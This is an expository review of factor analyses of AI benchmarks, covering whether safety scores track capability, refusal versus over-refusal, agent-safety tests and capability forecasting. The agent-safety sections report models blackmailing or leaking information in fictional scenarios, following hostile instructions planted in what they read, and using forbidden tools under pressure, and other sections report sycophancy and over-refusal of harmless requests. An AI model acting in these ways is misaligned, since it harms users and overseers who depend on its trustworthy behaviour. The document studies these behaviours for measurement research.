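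*CurveShift* (2026) proposes a test for this kind of break. It starts from a simple item response model, in which the chance of success depends only on the gap between a model's ability and a question's difficulty, and adds a term for hard questions answered by models of the reasoning era. If that term is zero, reasoning models are simply more able, but if it is positive, they do better on hard questions than their general ability predicts, so the benchmark no longer measures the same thing.

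The method has an ambiguity similar to the one between volatility and loadings in markets. Hard questions might instead separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than easy questions do, producing almost the same pattern of answers. *CurveShift* therefore fixes that sharpness in advance instead of estimating it, and the result depends on the value chosen.

So far, the arrival of reasoning models doesn't seem to resemble a crisis break. The general factor still dominates in tables full of recent models, and the weaker correlations in Krakauer's later periods could come from small samples and a narrower range of ability. The loadings may still have changed moderately, since none of these studies could have reliably detected such a change.

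### A panel that would show it

Researchers would need to run the same benchmarks on many models from every generation to settle the question. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) gave one set of cognitive tests to six versions of Google's Gemini. Six models from one developer can't support a factor analysis, and scores on one test, semantic knowledge, were already at the ceiling.

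The number of models matters most. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites Perlitz and co-authors' advice to use at least ten models, covering a range of ability, when measuring agreement between benchmarks. None of Krakauer's periods has that many. To detect a change between generations, a researcher would need about 56 separately trained models in each generation for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the correlation between two benchmarks from 0.90 to 0.73.

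Each benchmark should include questions from very easy to very hard, so that no generation scores near zero or the maximum. The testers should use the same prompts, tools and marking program for every model and keep each model's answer to every question. They could then look for questions that had become unusually easy for newer models and compare loadings with and without those questions. Old models would have to be retested under the new conditions, which is only possible if their developers still offer them or have published their weights.

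Researchers could test whether reasoning changes the loadings, because many reasoning models can run with reasoning switched on or off. They could give both versions the same tests in the same week. If the loadings differ between the two settings but not between older models and newer ones with reasoning off, then reasoning is responsible. If they differ between generations in both settings, the cause must be something else, such as new training data.

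The analysis should put all generations on the same scale. Standardising each generation separately would hide a change that affected all the loadings equally, and would make a narrower range of ability look like weaker loadings. It is better to fit two factor models that both let the average ability and its spread differ between generations, but only one of which lets the loadings differ.

A factor model whose loadings can change between generations will always fit at least as well as one with fixed loadings, because it is more flexible. To test whether the improvement is more than chance, researchers could simulate thousands of score tables from the fixed-loadings model, with the same number of AI models and the same spread of ability in each generation as in the real data. If the real improvement is larger than in 95% of the simulated tables, the loadings have probably changed. Researchers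 should choose the benchmarks and the dates that separate the generations before they see any scores, since trying several dividing lines would make it easy to find a break by accident.

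## Do safety measurements share the capability factor or have their own?

Almost every score in the tables so far measures what a model can do. Developers also test how models behave, for example whether they help with crimes, repeat common falsehoods or treat groups of people unequally. If a single factor covered these scores too, a model's general capability would roughly predict how safe it is. Capability does predict scores on some safety benchmarks, because they mostly measure knowledge or reasoning. It does not predict refusal of harmful requests, and scores on many other safety benchmarks are only weakly correlated even with each other.

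### Safety scores beside a capability score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the first broad comparison. They took 26 chat models and twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and ran PCA on the standardised scores. The first component explained 71% of the variance, and each model's component score served as its capability score. They then tested the same models on safety benchmarks, turned every scale so that higher meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation between each benchmark and the capability score. These are some of the results:

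| Benchmark | What counts as a good result | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday scenes | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
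| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless choices in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own view back | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average, and Ren and colleagues call correlations below 0.4 low. They conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability. Scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA also correlated with training compute, at 0.82 and 0.83, so a developer could raise them just by training a larger model.

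ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is wrong, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what it does. That may explain why the ETHICS correlation with capability has the opposite sign to the other two, but Ren and colleagues warn against guessing a benchmark's correlation from its description. For example, on BBQ, a test of social bias, the correlation with capability is −0.37 when the passage leaves the answer open and the model should say so, but 0.77 when the passage gives the answer, since the model then only has to read carefully.

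The weaker correlations are imprecise. With 26 models, a correlation of −0.31 has a 95% interval from about −0.63 to 0.08, so the jailbreak result doesn't establish that capable models are easier to jailbreak.

WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, which Ren and colleagues reversed so that less knowledge counts as safer. They conclude that developers can't easily use it to pass off capability as safety, because more capable models score worse. But reversing a scale only changes the sign of its loading in a factor analysis, and WMDP is tied to the general factor about as closely as QuALITY is. Willingness to share hazardous knowledge seems to be separate from having it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared models' hazardous biological knowledge with how often they refused dangerous requests and suggests that the two may be independent.

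### What the charge of safetywashing covers

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety. A developer could train a larger model, see its scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA rise, and announce a safer model without doing any safety work. Their real example is Google DeepMind's use of the version of BBQ in which the passage gives the answer. They want anyone who creates a new safety benchmark to publish its correlation with capability.

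The charge concerns who deserves credit and what researchers should work on. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, that is still an improvement, but it would have happened anyway. The estimate of "around half" also depends on which benchmarks count as safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues include QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do. Both are ordinary question-answering tests, so their high correlations with capability are unsurprising.

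A benchmark that tracks capability across models can still detect whether a safety technique works on one model. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, has two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy),

where accuracy is calculated separately for each level of confidence, and lower scores are better. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0 + 0.09. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate one looks better. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while the first part alone, as a root-mean-square error, correlated at only 0.20. For a single model whose accuracy stays the same, however, a better Brier score does mean better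 calibration. Ren and colleagues accept this, but they expect researchers to drop such careful comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular.

A correlation between capability and a safety score also doesn't show that capability produced the score. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, attacks succeeded less often where the model did better on general knowledge questions, with a correlation of −0.47. After the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. The original correlation therefore came from overall differences between models and between languages, which could have causes other than capability.

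### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked how many factors underlie safety benchmarks, leaving capability aside. They tested 192 AI models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 questions in all. They fitted an item response model to each benchmark to estimate each AI model's ability on it. They then ran a factor analysis on the abilities of the 134 AI models with complete data, allowing the factors to correlate.

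One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. A single factor fitted badly, with a root-mean-square error of approximation of 0.32, where 0.06 or less is good. The comparative fit index was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. The choice of three factors is uncertain, because one version of parallel analysis kept three and another kept two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are confident only that there are at least two.

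| Factor | Benchmarks | Marking method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (in reverse) | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Classifier or similarity score |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Search for set phrases |

The factor names fit loosely. For example, Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, but it belongs to the truthfulness factor. The three groups of benchmarks also match three ways of marking answers, so differences in marking may account for part of what separates the factors. The contextual harm factor is the most doubtful because it rests on two benchmarks that correlate at 0.58 and are the only two marked by searching for phrases. That factor also correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness.

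Refusal strictness has better support. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusing harmful requests, and their scores correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard tests for over-refusal by rewarding answers to harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Its scores correlate with those of the other two at between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse harmful requests more often therefore tend to refuse harmless ones more often too.

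No two of the main capability benchmarks have a negative relationship this strong. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted one factor to individual answers, HarmBench loaded at 0.92 and OR-Bench-Hard at −0.64. Because the signs are opposite, this is not a general factor of safety. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard would make the signs agree, but a high score on the factor would then mean that a model refuses many requests, whether or not they are harmful.

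This makes an average safety score misleading. Suppose an index averages HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. A model that refuses everything scores 100, 100 and 0, and its average of 67 beats that of a model that makes the right choice 65% of the time on all three.

One factor may be enough to describe refusal itself. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) ran a factor analysis on answers to MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, and found a first eigenvalue 7.4 times the second. The paper concludes that models refuse different kinds of harm through a shared mechanism, but Thomson's model shows that a dominant factor can't establish that by itself. The paper also cites more direct evidence from research on models' internal activity, which found that refusal depended on a single direction.

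### Benchmarks with the same label

The agreement between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench is unusual among a wider set of benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They dropped four saturated benchmarks and four whose required answer format had distorted the rankings. They then labelled each benchmark with the concept its authors say it measures, such as reasoning, refusal or bias, and compared how the benchmarks rank the models.

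Except for summarisation, benchmarks with different capability labels correlated as strongly as benchmarks with the same one. The average correlation between safety benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower than between capability benchmarks with the same label. Among tests of refusal, bias and unsafe-text detection, many pairs had correlations near or below zero.

Some safety benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability than with other benchmarks of the same type. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, and Burnell and colleagues had found in 2023 that it loaded on a reasoning factor. One BBQ question asks whether Maria or John is strong, given only that both often go to the gym. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because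 it reasons poorly.

How a benchmark asks and marks its questions also affects the rankings. Desai and colleagues took the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks and predicted the correlation between each pair from whether the two shared a label and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, exact match with a reference answer, and free text marked by a language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format but only 0.138 for a shared label.

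When the researchers divided tests only by whether a language model marked them, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of the label vanished. That comparison probably exaggerates the role of format, because every benchmark marked by a language model was a safety benchmark, so "same format" nearly meant "both refusal" or "both capability". The multiple-choice version of SG-Bench is clearer evidence that format matters. It tests refusal, but its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of other refusal tests. Similarly, race and gender scores from the same bias benchmark agreed far better than scores for the same group from two different benchmarks.

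Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for models released before October 2024 and models released since:

| Measure | 27 earlier models | 26 later models |
|---|---|---|
| Average same-label correlation, capability minus safety | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Coefficient for format minus coefficient for label | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Average correlation of refusal with avoiding over-refusal | −0.51 | −0.30 |

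Eight of the nine main results held in both halves, and the ninth kept its direction but became too imprecise to confirm. Safety benchmarks therefore already disagreed before reasoning models arrived. Changes in the size of the results are less certain because each half has fewer than 30 models. The results are also averages over many benchmarks, so they could stay the same even if individual loadings changed.

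### Tests of AI agents

Agent benchmarks test what a model does with tools, and capability may affect this differently from how it affects what the model writes in a chat. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. In R-Judge, the model reads records of agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows hostile instructions planted in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks when asked. The three benchmarks that most models completed ranked the same 18 models differently, with a median correlation of 0.22.

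Wang and colleagues also tested models in fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information. They measured capability as the average of standardised MMLU and GPQA scores. Among 21 models, capability and good behaviour in these scenarios correlated at −0.45, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. Among 19 models added later, the correlation was +0.07.

The samples are too small to show that the problem has faded in newer models. If the true correlation were the same in both groups, a difference this large would arise about one time in ten. Wang and colleagues compared the original group with all 40 models and estimated the change at 0.27, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.78. They had already seen one apparent pattern disappear in a larger sample. The correlation between safety on AgentHarm and recognising harmless records in R-Judge was −0.64 with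 seven models but +0.02 with 18.

Another drawback of AgentHarm is that it counts an agent as safe if it attempts a harmful task and fails, so incompetence can make weak models look safe. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid this. Each scenario gives the agent a task and two tools described as able to complete it, one safe and one forbidden. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent receives up to twelve increasingly urgent messages telling it to finish. The forbidden tool needs no input, so even a weak model can use it.

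Under this pressure, models used the forbidden tool in 47% of scenarios on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in 79%. Safety correlated at only about 0.10 with the models' user ratings on Arena, which suggests that capability has little influence on whether a model uses the forbidden tool once every model is able to do harm. But this estimate is imprecise, because even with 20 models, a measured correlation of 0.10 would be compatible with true values from about −0.36 to 0.52.

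### Why safety may need more factors

Developers all try to raise capability scores, but they disagree about how readily a model should refuse. Suppose a model rates the danger of each request and refuses when the rating exceeds a threshold. The ratings average 0 for harmless requests and d for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A larger d means the model is better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, while the threshold is a policy choice.

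| Model | d | Threshold | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 69% |
| Stricter | 1 | −0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| More discerning | 2 | 1 | 84% | 84% |

Greater discernment raises both scores, while greater strictness raises one and lowers the other. If thresholds vary around the midpoint d/2 independently of d, and there is no noise, the share of each score's variance that comes from strictness is

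(1 − r)/2,

where r is the correlation between the two scores after converting the percentages to the scale of the ratings. A correlation of −0.7, typical of what Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found, would mean that strictness accounts for 85% of the differences between models and discernment for 15%. On this picture, refusal scores mostly record what developers chose.

The agent-safety audit also suggests that developers' choices affect safety. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that developers accounted for about a third of the differences between models in the blackmail and leaking scenarios, and for more than half in a jailbreak test. Among models from the same developer, capability and safety had little relation on average (−0.14 and 0.26). These figures are rough because each developer contributed only a few models.

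Definitions of safety also differ. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a shift from counting refusals to assessing whether an answer is both safe and helpful, for instance because it explains why the model can't do what the user asked. A bare refusal would pass the older tests but do poorly on the newer ones.

Graders also add variation, which Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured directly in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They took five benchmarks based on AI providers' usage policies and combined each set of prompts with each of the five graders. Thirteen models answered every prompt once, so all the graders judged identical answers. The median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points when the grader changed and 9.9 points when the prompts changed. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the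 comparison suggestive because it covers only 13 models.

In the most extreme case, the ForbiddenQuestions grader marked 97% of the answers to its own prompts as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench grader marked about 12% of the same answers as unsafe. A grader that raised every model's unsafe rate by the same amount would not create a new factor, because standardising removes differences in the average. But the order of the models changed too. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, while one model fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine places out of 13, depending on the prompts and the grader. Benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate.

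### Or are the tests poor?

Weak correlations between safety benchmarks could instead mean that the benchmarks are bad at measuring something simple. Random error alone lowers a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2),

where reliability is the share of a test's variance that isn't error. Two tests with reliabilities of 0.5 would correlate at only 0.5 even if they measured exactly the same thing.

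Some of the scoring is poor. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model flags with the share of its warnings that are right. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 2 × 0.527/1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Small changes of wording can matter as much as the choice of score. In PropensityBench, OpenAI's o4-mini used the forbidden tools in 16% of scenarios when their names sounded harmful and in 59% when the names sounded harmless, though the tools and the warnings about them were the same.

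Random error can't explain the trade-off in refusal, however, because it pulls correlations towards zero and would not produce one of −0.7. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench also correlate at 0.89, so neither can contain much random error. Agent tests can also agree when they target the same behaviour. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, and safety on the two correlated at 0.72 after adjusting for capability.

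Desai and colleagues warn against treating weak correlations as proof of poor tests. They compare safety to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up five signs. The signs don't have to correlate for the total to be useful. Safety may also be formative, meaning that it is a sum of separate hazards with no single trait behind them. People would then have to set the weights in a safety index by judging which harms matter most, because PCA can only show which scores vary together.

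For privacy and bias, the evidence doesn't yet favour either reading. Applying Khan and Hadfield-Menell's design to more benchmarks and models could help. If two privacy benchmarks begin to agree once they use the same grader, differences in grading caused their disagreement. If they still disagree, they probably test different behaviours.

### Capability and safety in one table

A direct answer would require a factor analysis of many models' scores on many safety and capability benchmarks, and nobody appears to have published one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues include no capability scores. Wang and colleagues ran PCA on five measures of safety and capability, but with only 18 models, parallel analysis kept no factors. Desai and colleagues released safety and capability scores for 53 models, but they left removing the first component to future work.

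*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) comes closest to answering this question. It combines capability scores into a composite, uses the composite to predict scores on each alignment evaluation, and runs PCA on the residuals. The first component explained 28.8% of the remaining variance, compared with 15.3–20.8% expected by chance. In a separate check, a component fitted to all but one of the alignment evaluations could predict the one left out. So the alignment evaluations share some variation beyond measured capability, though much less than capability benchmarks share with each other.

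An imperfect capability composite could produce such a component by itself. Suppose ten evaluations each correlate at 0.8 with true capability and have nothing else in common, and the composite correlates at 0.9 with true capability. The evaluations would correlate with each other at 0.64 before adjusting for the composite and at 0.25 afterward. But the first component's share of the variance would fall from 68% to 33%. In the study, that share was about the same before and after the adjustment, so leftover capability is unlikely to be the main explanation.

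Researchers who put capability and safety scores in one table will need to look at the size of the loadings as well as their signs. Suppose ten capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.7, ten safety benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.2, and each capability benchmark correlates with each safety benchmark at 0.1. The first component has positive weights on all 20, so it would count as a general factor, but it explains 72% of the variance in each capability benchmark and only 3% in each safety benchmark.

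The second component in this example mainly measures safety and has an eigenvalue of 2.6. With 53 models, noise would rarely produce a second eigenvalue above about 1.7. Counting each of the 31 model families in the data from Desai and colleagues as a single case would raise that threshold only to about 2.1. Their published scores should therefore be enough to detect a common safety factor this strong, if one exists.

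## Can the factors forecast what later models will do?

A forecaster might use the factors to predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others, or to predict how capable next year's models will be. PCA helps with the first task because it describes how scores move together. It can't do the second alone because it ignores the order in which models were released, so shuffling the rows of a score matrix doesn't change the loadings or explained shares. To predict the general factor for future models, a forecaster has to add a trend in time or in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

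BenchPress needed some of a new model's scores to predict the rest, so it could not make predictions for a model that nobody had tested.

### Observational scaling laws

Developers have long used scaling laws to predict how a model will improve if they train a larger version in the same way. Most outside researchers can't afford to train such a series, and most public model families come in only three to five sizes. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed pooling data from many families instead. They assumed that all models share a few underlying abilities and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities.

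Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and HellaSwag. Less than 1% of the scores were missing. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. They called these components "principal capabilities". The first is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming.

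Two equations connect compute to performance on a new task. Within a family,

capability = θ × log(compute) + ν,

where θ and ν are specific to the family. Across all families,

error on the task = h × σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α),

where S₁ to S₃ are the model's three component scores and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the S-curve of item response theory. The constant h, between 0.8 and 1, allows for tasks that a model can sometimes get right by guessing.

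Within each family whose models shared a training method, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9. With only three models, an R² that high would occur by chance about one time in five, so a single small family is weak evidence, but chance is unlikely to explain the same result in many families.

### How well did the predictions hold up?

To test the second equation, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then used it to predict the performance of the other 30. The four tasks were subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Earlier researchers had called these tasks "emergent" because models seemed to go suddenly from failure to success as they grew. Performance followed a smooth S-curve when plotted against the components. The equation predicted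 the stronger models' performance accurately, even though some of the weaker models it was fitted to did barely better than chance. Predictions from compute alone were much worse, probably because model families use compute so differently.

The method also predicted how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 would do on AgentBench, and GPT-4 on AgentBoard, from weaker models' results. Both benchmarks are collections of tasks for AI agents. HumanEval, a programming test, had a large weight in the predictions for both benchmarks, so programming skill seems to matter for agents beyond its part in a general average. But these are only three predictions about two models.

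In a stronger test, Ruan and colleagues published predictions in May 2024, before the models used to test them existed. By September they had results for 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the published curves still predicted performance on the emergent tasks well. However, the test covered only four months and ended before reasoning models arrived.

In all these tests, the method used the stronger models' scores on the standard benchmarks. The tests therefore show that relations between scores can extend to more capable models, but not that anyone can predict how capable those models will be. Predicting that would require the new model's compute and its family's values of θ and ν. A new family has no earlier models from which to estimate θ and ν, and many developers don't publish their compute.

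The later comparison by Kearns was inconclusive, since his structured model had a smaller average error but not significantly so.

### Joining old benchmarks to new ones

The Epoch Capabilities Index follows a single ability over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the December 2025 paper behind it, models each score as

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. This is an item response model with a whole benchmark in place of each question.

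Two benchmarks can be placed on the same scale if some models have been tested on both. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, and both it and a harder one have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0. A second model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 2. It scores 27% on the hard benchmark, which puts that benchmark's difficulty one unit above the model's capability, at 3. A new model that scores 73% on the hard benchmark has a capability of 4. The new model is therefore four units above the old one, although they have no benchmark in common.

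The slopes are also unknown, so the method estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty would not change the predicted scores, and neither would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The paper therefore fixes the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

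The scale also predicted METR time horizons, which were not part of its own data. The paper fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had one, then tested it on the rest, where the R² was 0.85. The median R² was 0.62 for the individual benchmarks that had enough models in common with METR's data.

### Extending the trend

Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The method uses no information about release dates or compute, so it did not force the scores to follow a straight line over time. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the rate to 0.42.

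As a test, the paper extended the line from September 2024, a cut-off chosen as a hard case. The projection slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because reasoning models arrived just after the cut-off.

Newer index values allow a rough second test. In the paper's units, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 or 1.97, depending on the version, and GPT-5 scored 2.65. On this scale, a rate of 0.55 units a year equals 13 to 16 points a year on the public index. The trend would have added about 16 to 20 points between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The leaders had gained slightly more than 16 points since GPT-5, close to the bottom of the predicted range.

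The test is rough because Epoch AI refits the index whenever it adds data, which can change old values. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Fable 5.1 164 points, GPT-6 Astra 166 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Differences of a point or two between leading models therefore mean little.

A trend in time can't say what would happen if developers stopped increasing compute so quickly. For that, the paper fits

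capability = k × log(compute) + b,

where b stands for the quality of training methods. Three Llama families give an average k of 0.168, and b rose by about 0.30 units a year among frontier models. The remaining 0.25 units of yearly progress would correspond to compute growing about 4.5 times a year. If that growth slowed to doubling each year, the same equation would predict progress of 0.41 units a year instead of 0.55. This is a much weaker forecast than it looks, because the estimates of how much better methods add at fixed compute range from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

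The paper also tested for a change in the rate of progress by fitting two straight lines that meet at the best-fitting date. The slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024, a factor of 1.95, just below the paper's threshold of 2. In simulated data with no acceleration, the method wrongly detected it 38% of the time on average. The result therefore justifies a closer look at 2024 but doesn't prove that progress accelerated.

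### Do equal steps mean equal gains?

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the data establish only the models' order. The distances between them come from the assumption that scores follow an S-curve on every benchmark, with only its position and steepness varying.

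The Rosetta Stone paper's own results support this objection. Replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% gave practically the same fit, with an R² of 0.868 compared with 0.864 for the S-curve. Going from 50% to 73% takes the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88% on the S-curve, but about 1.5 times as much on the straight line.

The choice of scale matters even more when the scales are exponentially related, as capability and time horizon are. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, with 719 minutes. The update is a moderate step on a logarithmic scale, but if capability were proportional to time horizon, it would have been a larger advance than all previous AI progress combined.

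A forecaster has to choose a scale for capability, because a trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another. Suppose the best models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 in three successive years. Extending the line gives 4 for the fourth year. If the forecaster instead converts each value C to exp(C), extends the line through the last two values and converts the result back, the forecast is 3.5. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 4 and a slope of 1, the two forecasts correspond to scores of 50% and 38%. The actual score can show which scale gave the better forecast, but not which one measures the true size of an advance.

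The essay also questions whether progress accelerated in 2024. Suppose a model's score on a benchmark rises from 50% to 73% in a year. If the benchmark's slope is 1, capability has risen by one unit, but if the slope is 2, by only half a unit. An error in the estimated slopes of new benchmarks therefore looks like a change in the speed of progress. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have estimated slopes about 1.5 times those of earlier benchmarks, and many test the mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning that reasoning models excel at. METR's time horizons might have a similar problem, since they combine a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones that may separate models more sharply.

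If so, the acceleration in both measures could come from the changing tests. The essay's evidence is, by its own account, far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really be steeper, in which case the index already accounts for this correctly.

### Four abilities instead of one

A single index also works poorly when abilities don't rise together. People find the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI easy and graduate-level science questions hard, while for many AI models the reverse is true. A September 2026 extension of the index therefore estimates four abilities for each model and for nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark loads positively on all four abilities, and strength in one can compensate for weakness in another.

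The scores alone were not enough to determine the four abilities. Only 6% of the table was filled, with about six scores per test-taker, and repeated runs of the fitting program settled on two different sets of abilities, so the researchers added two assumptions. The first was a firm ranking of some human groups, with experts, for example, doing at least as well as generalists on every ability. The second was a softer expectation that each new model in a family improves on the last, and by more if more time has passed.

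With both assumptions, all ten runs agreed on what the abilities were. They still disagreed about where the human groups stood, with six runs settling on one solution and four on another. The two solutions described the observed scores equally well but gave different forecasts of when AI would match people:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Six runs | Four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, VPCT | Probably past average people; domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 | Still below average people |
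| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Probably past every human group | Nearly the same |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | Skilled generalists around September 2026; committees of experts by mid-2027 | Soon past every human group |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | No forecast | No forecast |

The fourth ability has no forecast because nobody had run its main benchmarks on recent models. The dates forecast for the other abilities are more precise than the evidence supports. They assume that the rate of the last 18 months will continue, and their 95% intervals extend several more years. Some of the upward trend in the estimates for new models with few scores also comes from the assumption that models improve within families, rather than from the data.

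Four abilities predicted left-out scores much better than one did. This is good evidence that one scale can't describe people and AI models together, but weaker evidence that AI models alone need four. The main limitation is that the test filled gaps in an existing table and did not check whether four trends would have forecast later models better than one.

### Tests on real work

Forecasts of benchmark scores are mainly useful if the scores reflect what models can do in practice. Epoch AI has tested this on its own work, with tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores of six models, at 65% each. The two were within a couple of points of each other on the index, so at that stage the index was consistent with the results on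 Epoch's tasks.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, which were roughly tied there. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Some of that gap could be luck, because the October round had only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of 7.5 points. A gap of 17 points would then be unlikely to arise by chance between two equally good models, though it would be less surprising as the largest of several gaps.

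The gap may instead reflect differences in specific abilities, which the index averages together. Before this round, GPT-6 Astra had scored 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but only 164 on its software engineering index, where Fable 5.1 had 167. A model can lead in one area and trail in the other with no change in its general score. Hong, Burnham and Bye also point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train for them.

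Other tests of practical work don't always favour Fable. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks Astra second to Fable 5.2 on that broader index. When models are this close in general ability, the choice of tasks can decide which one comes first.

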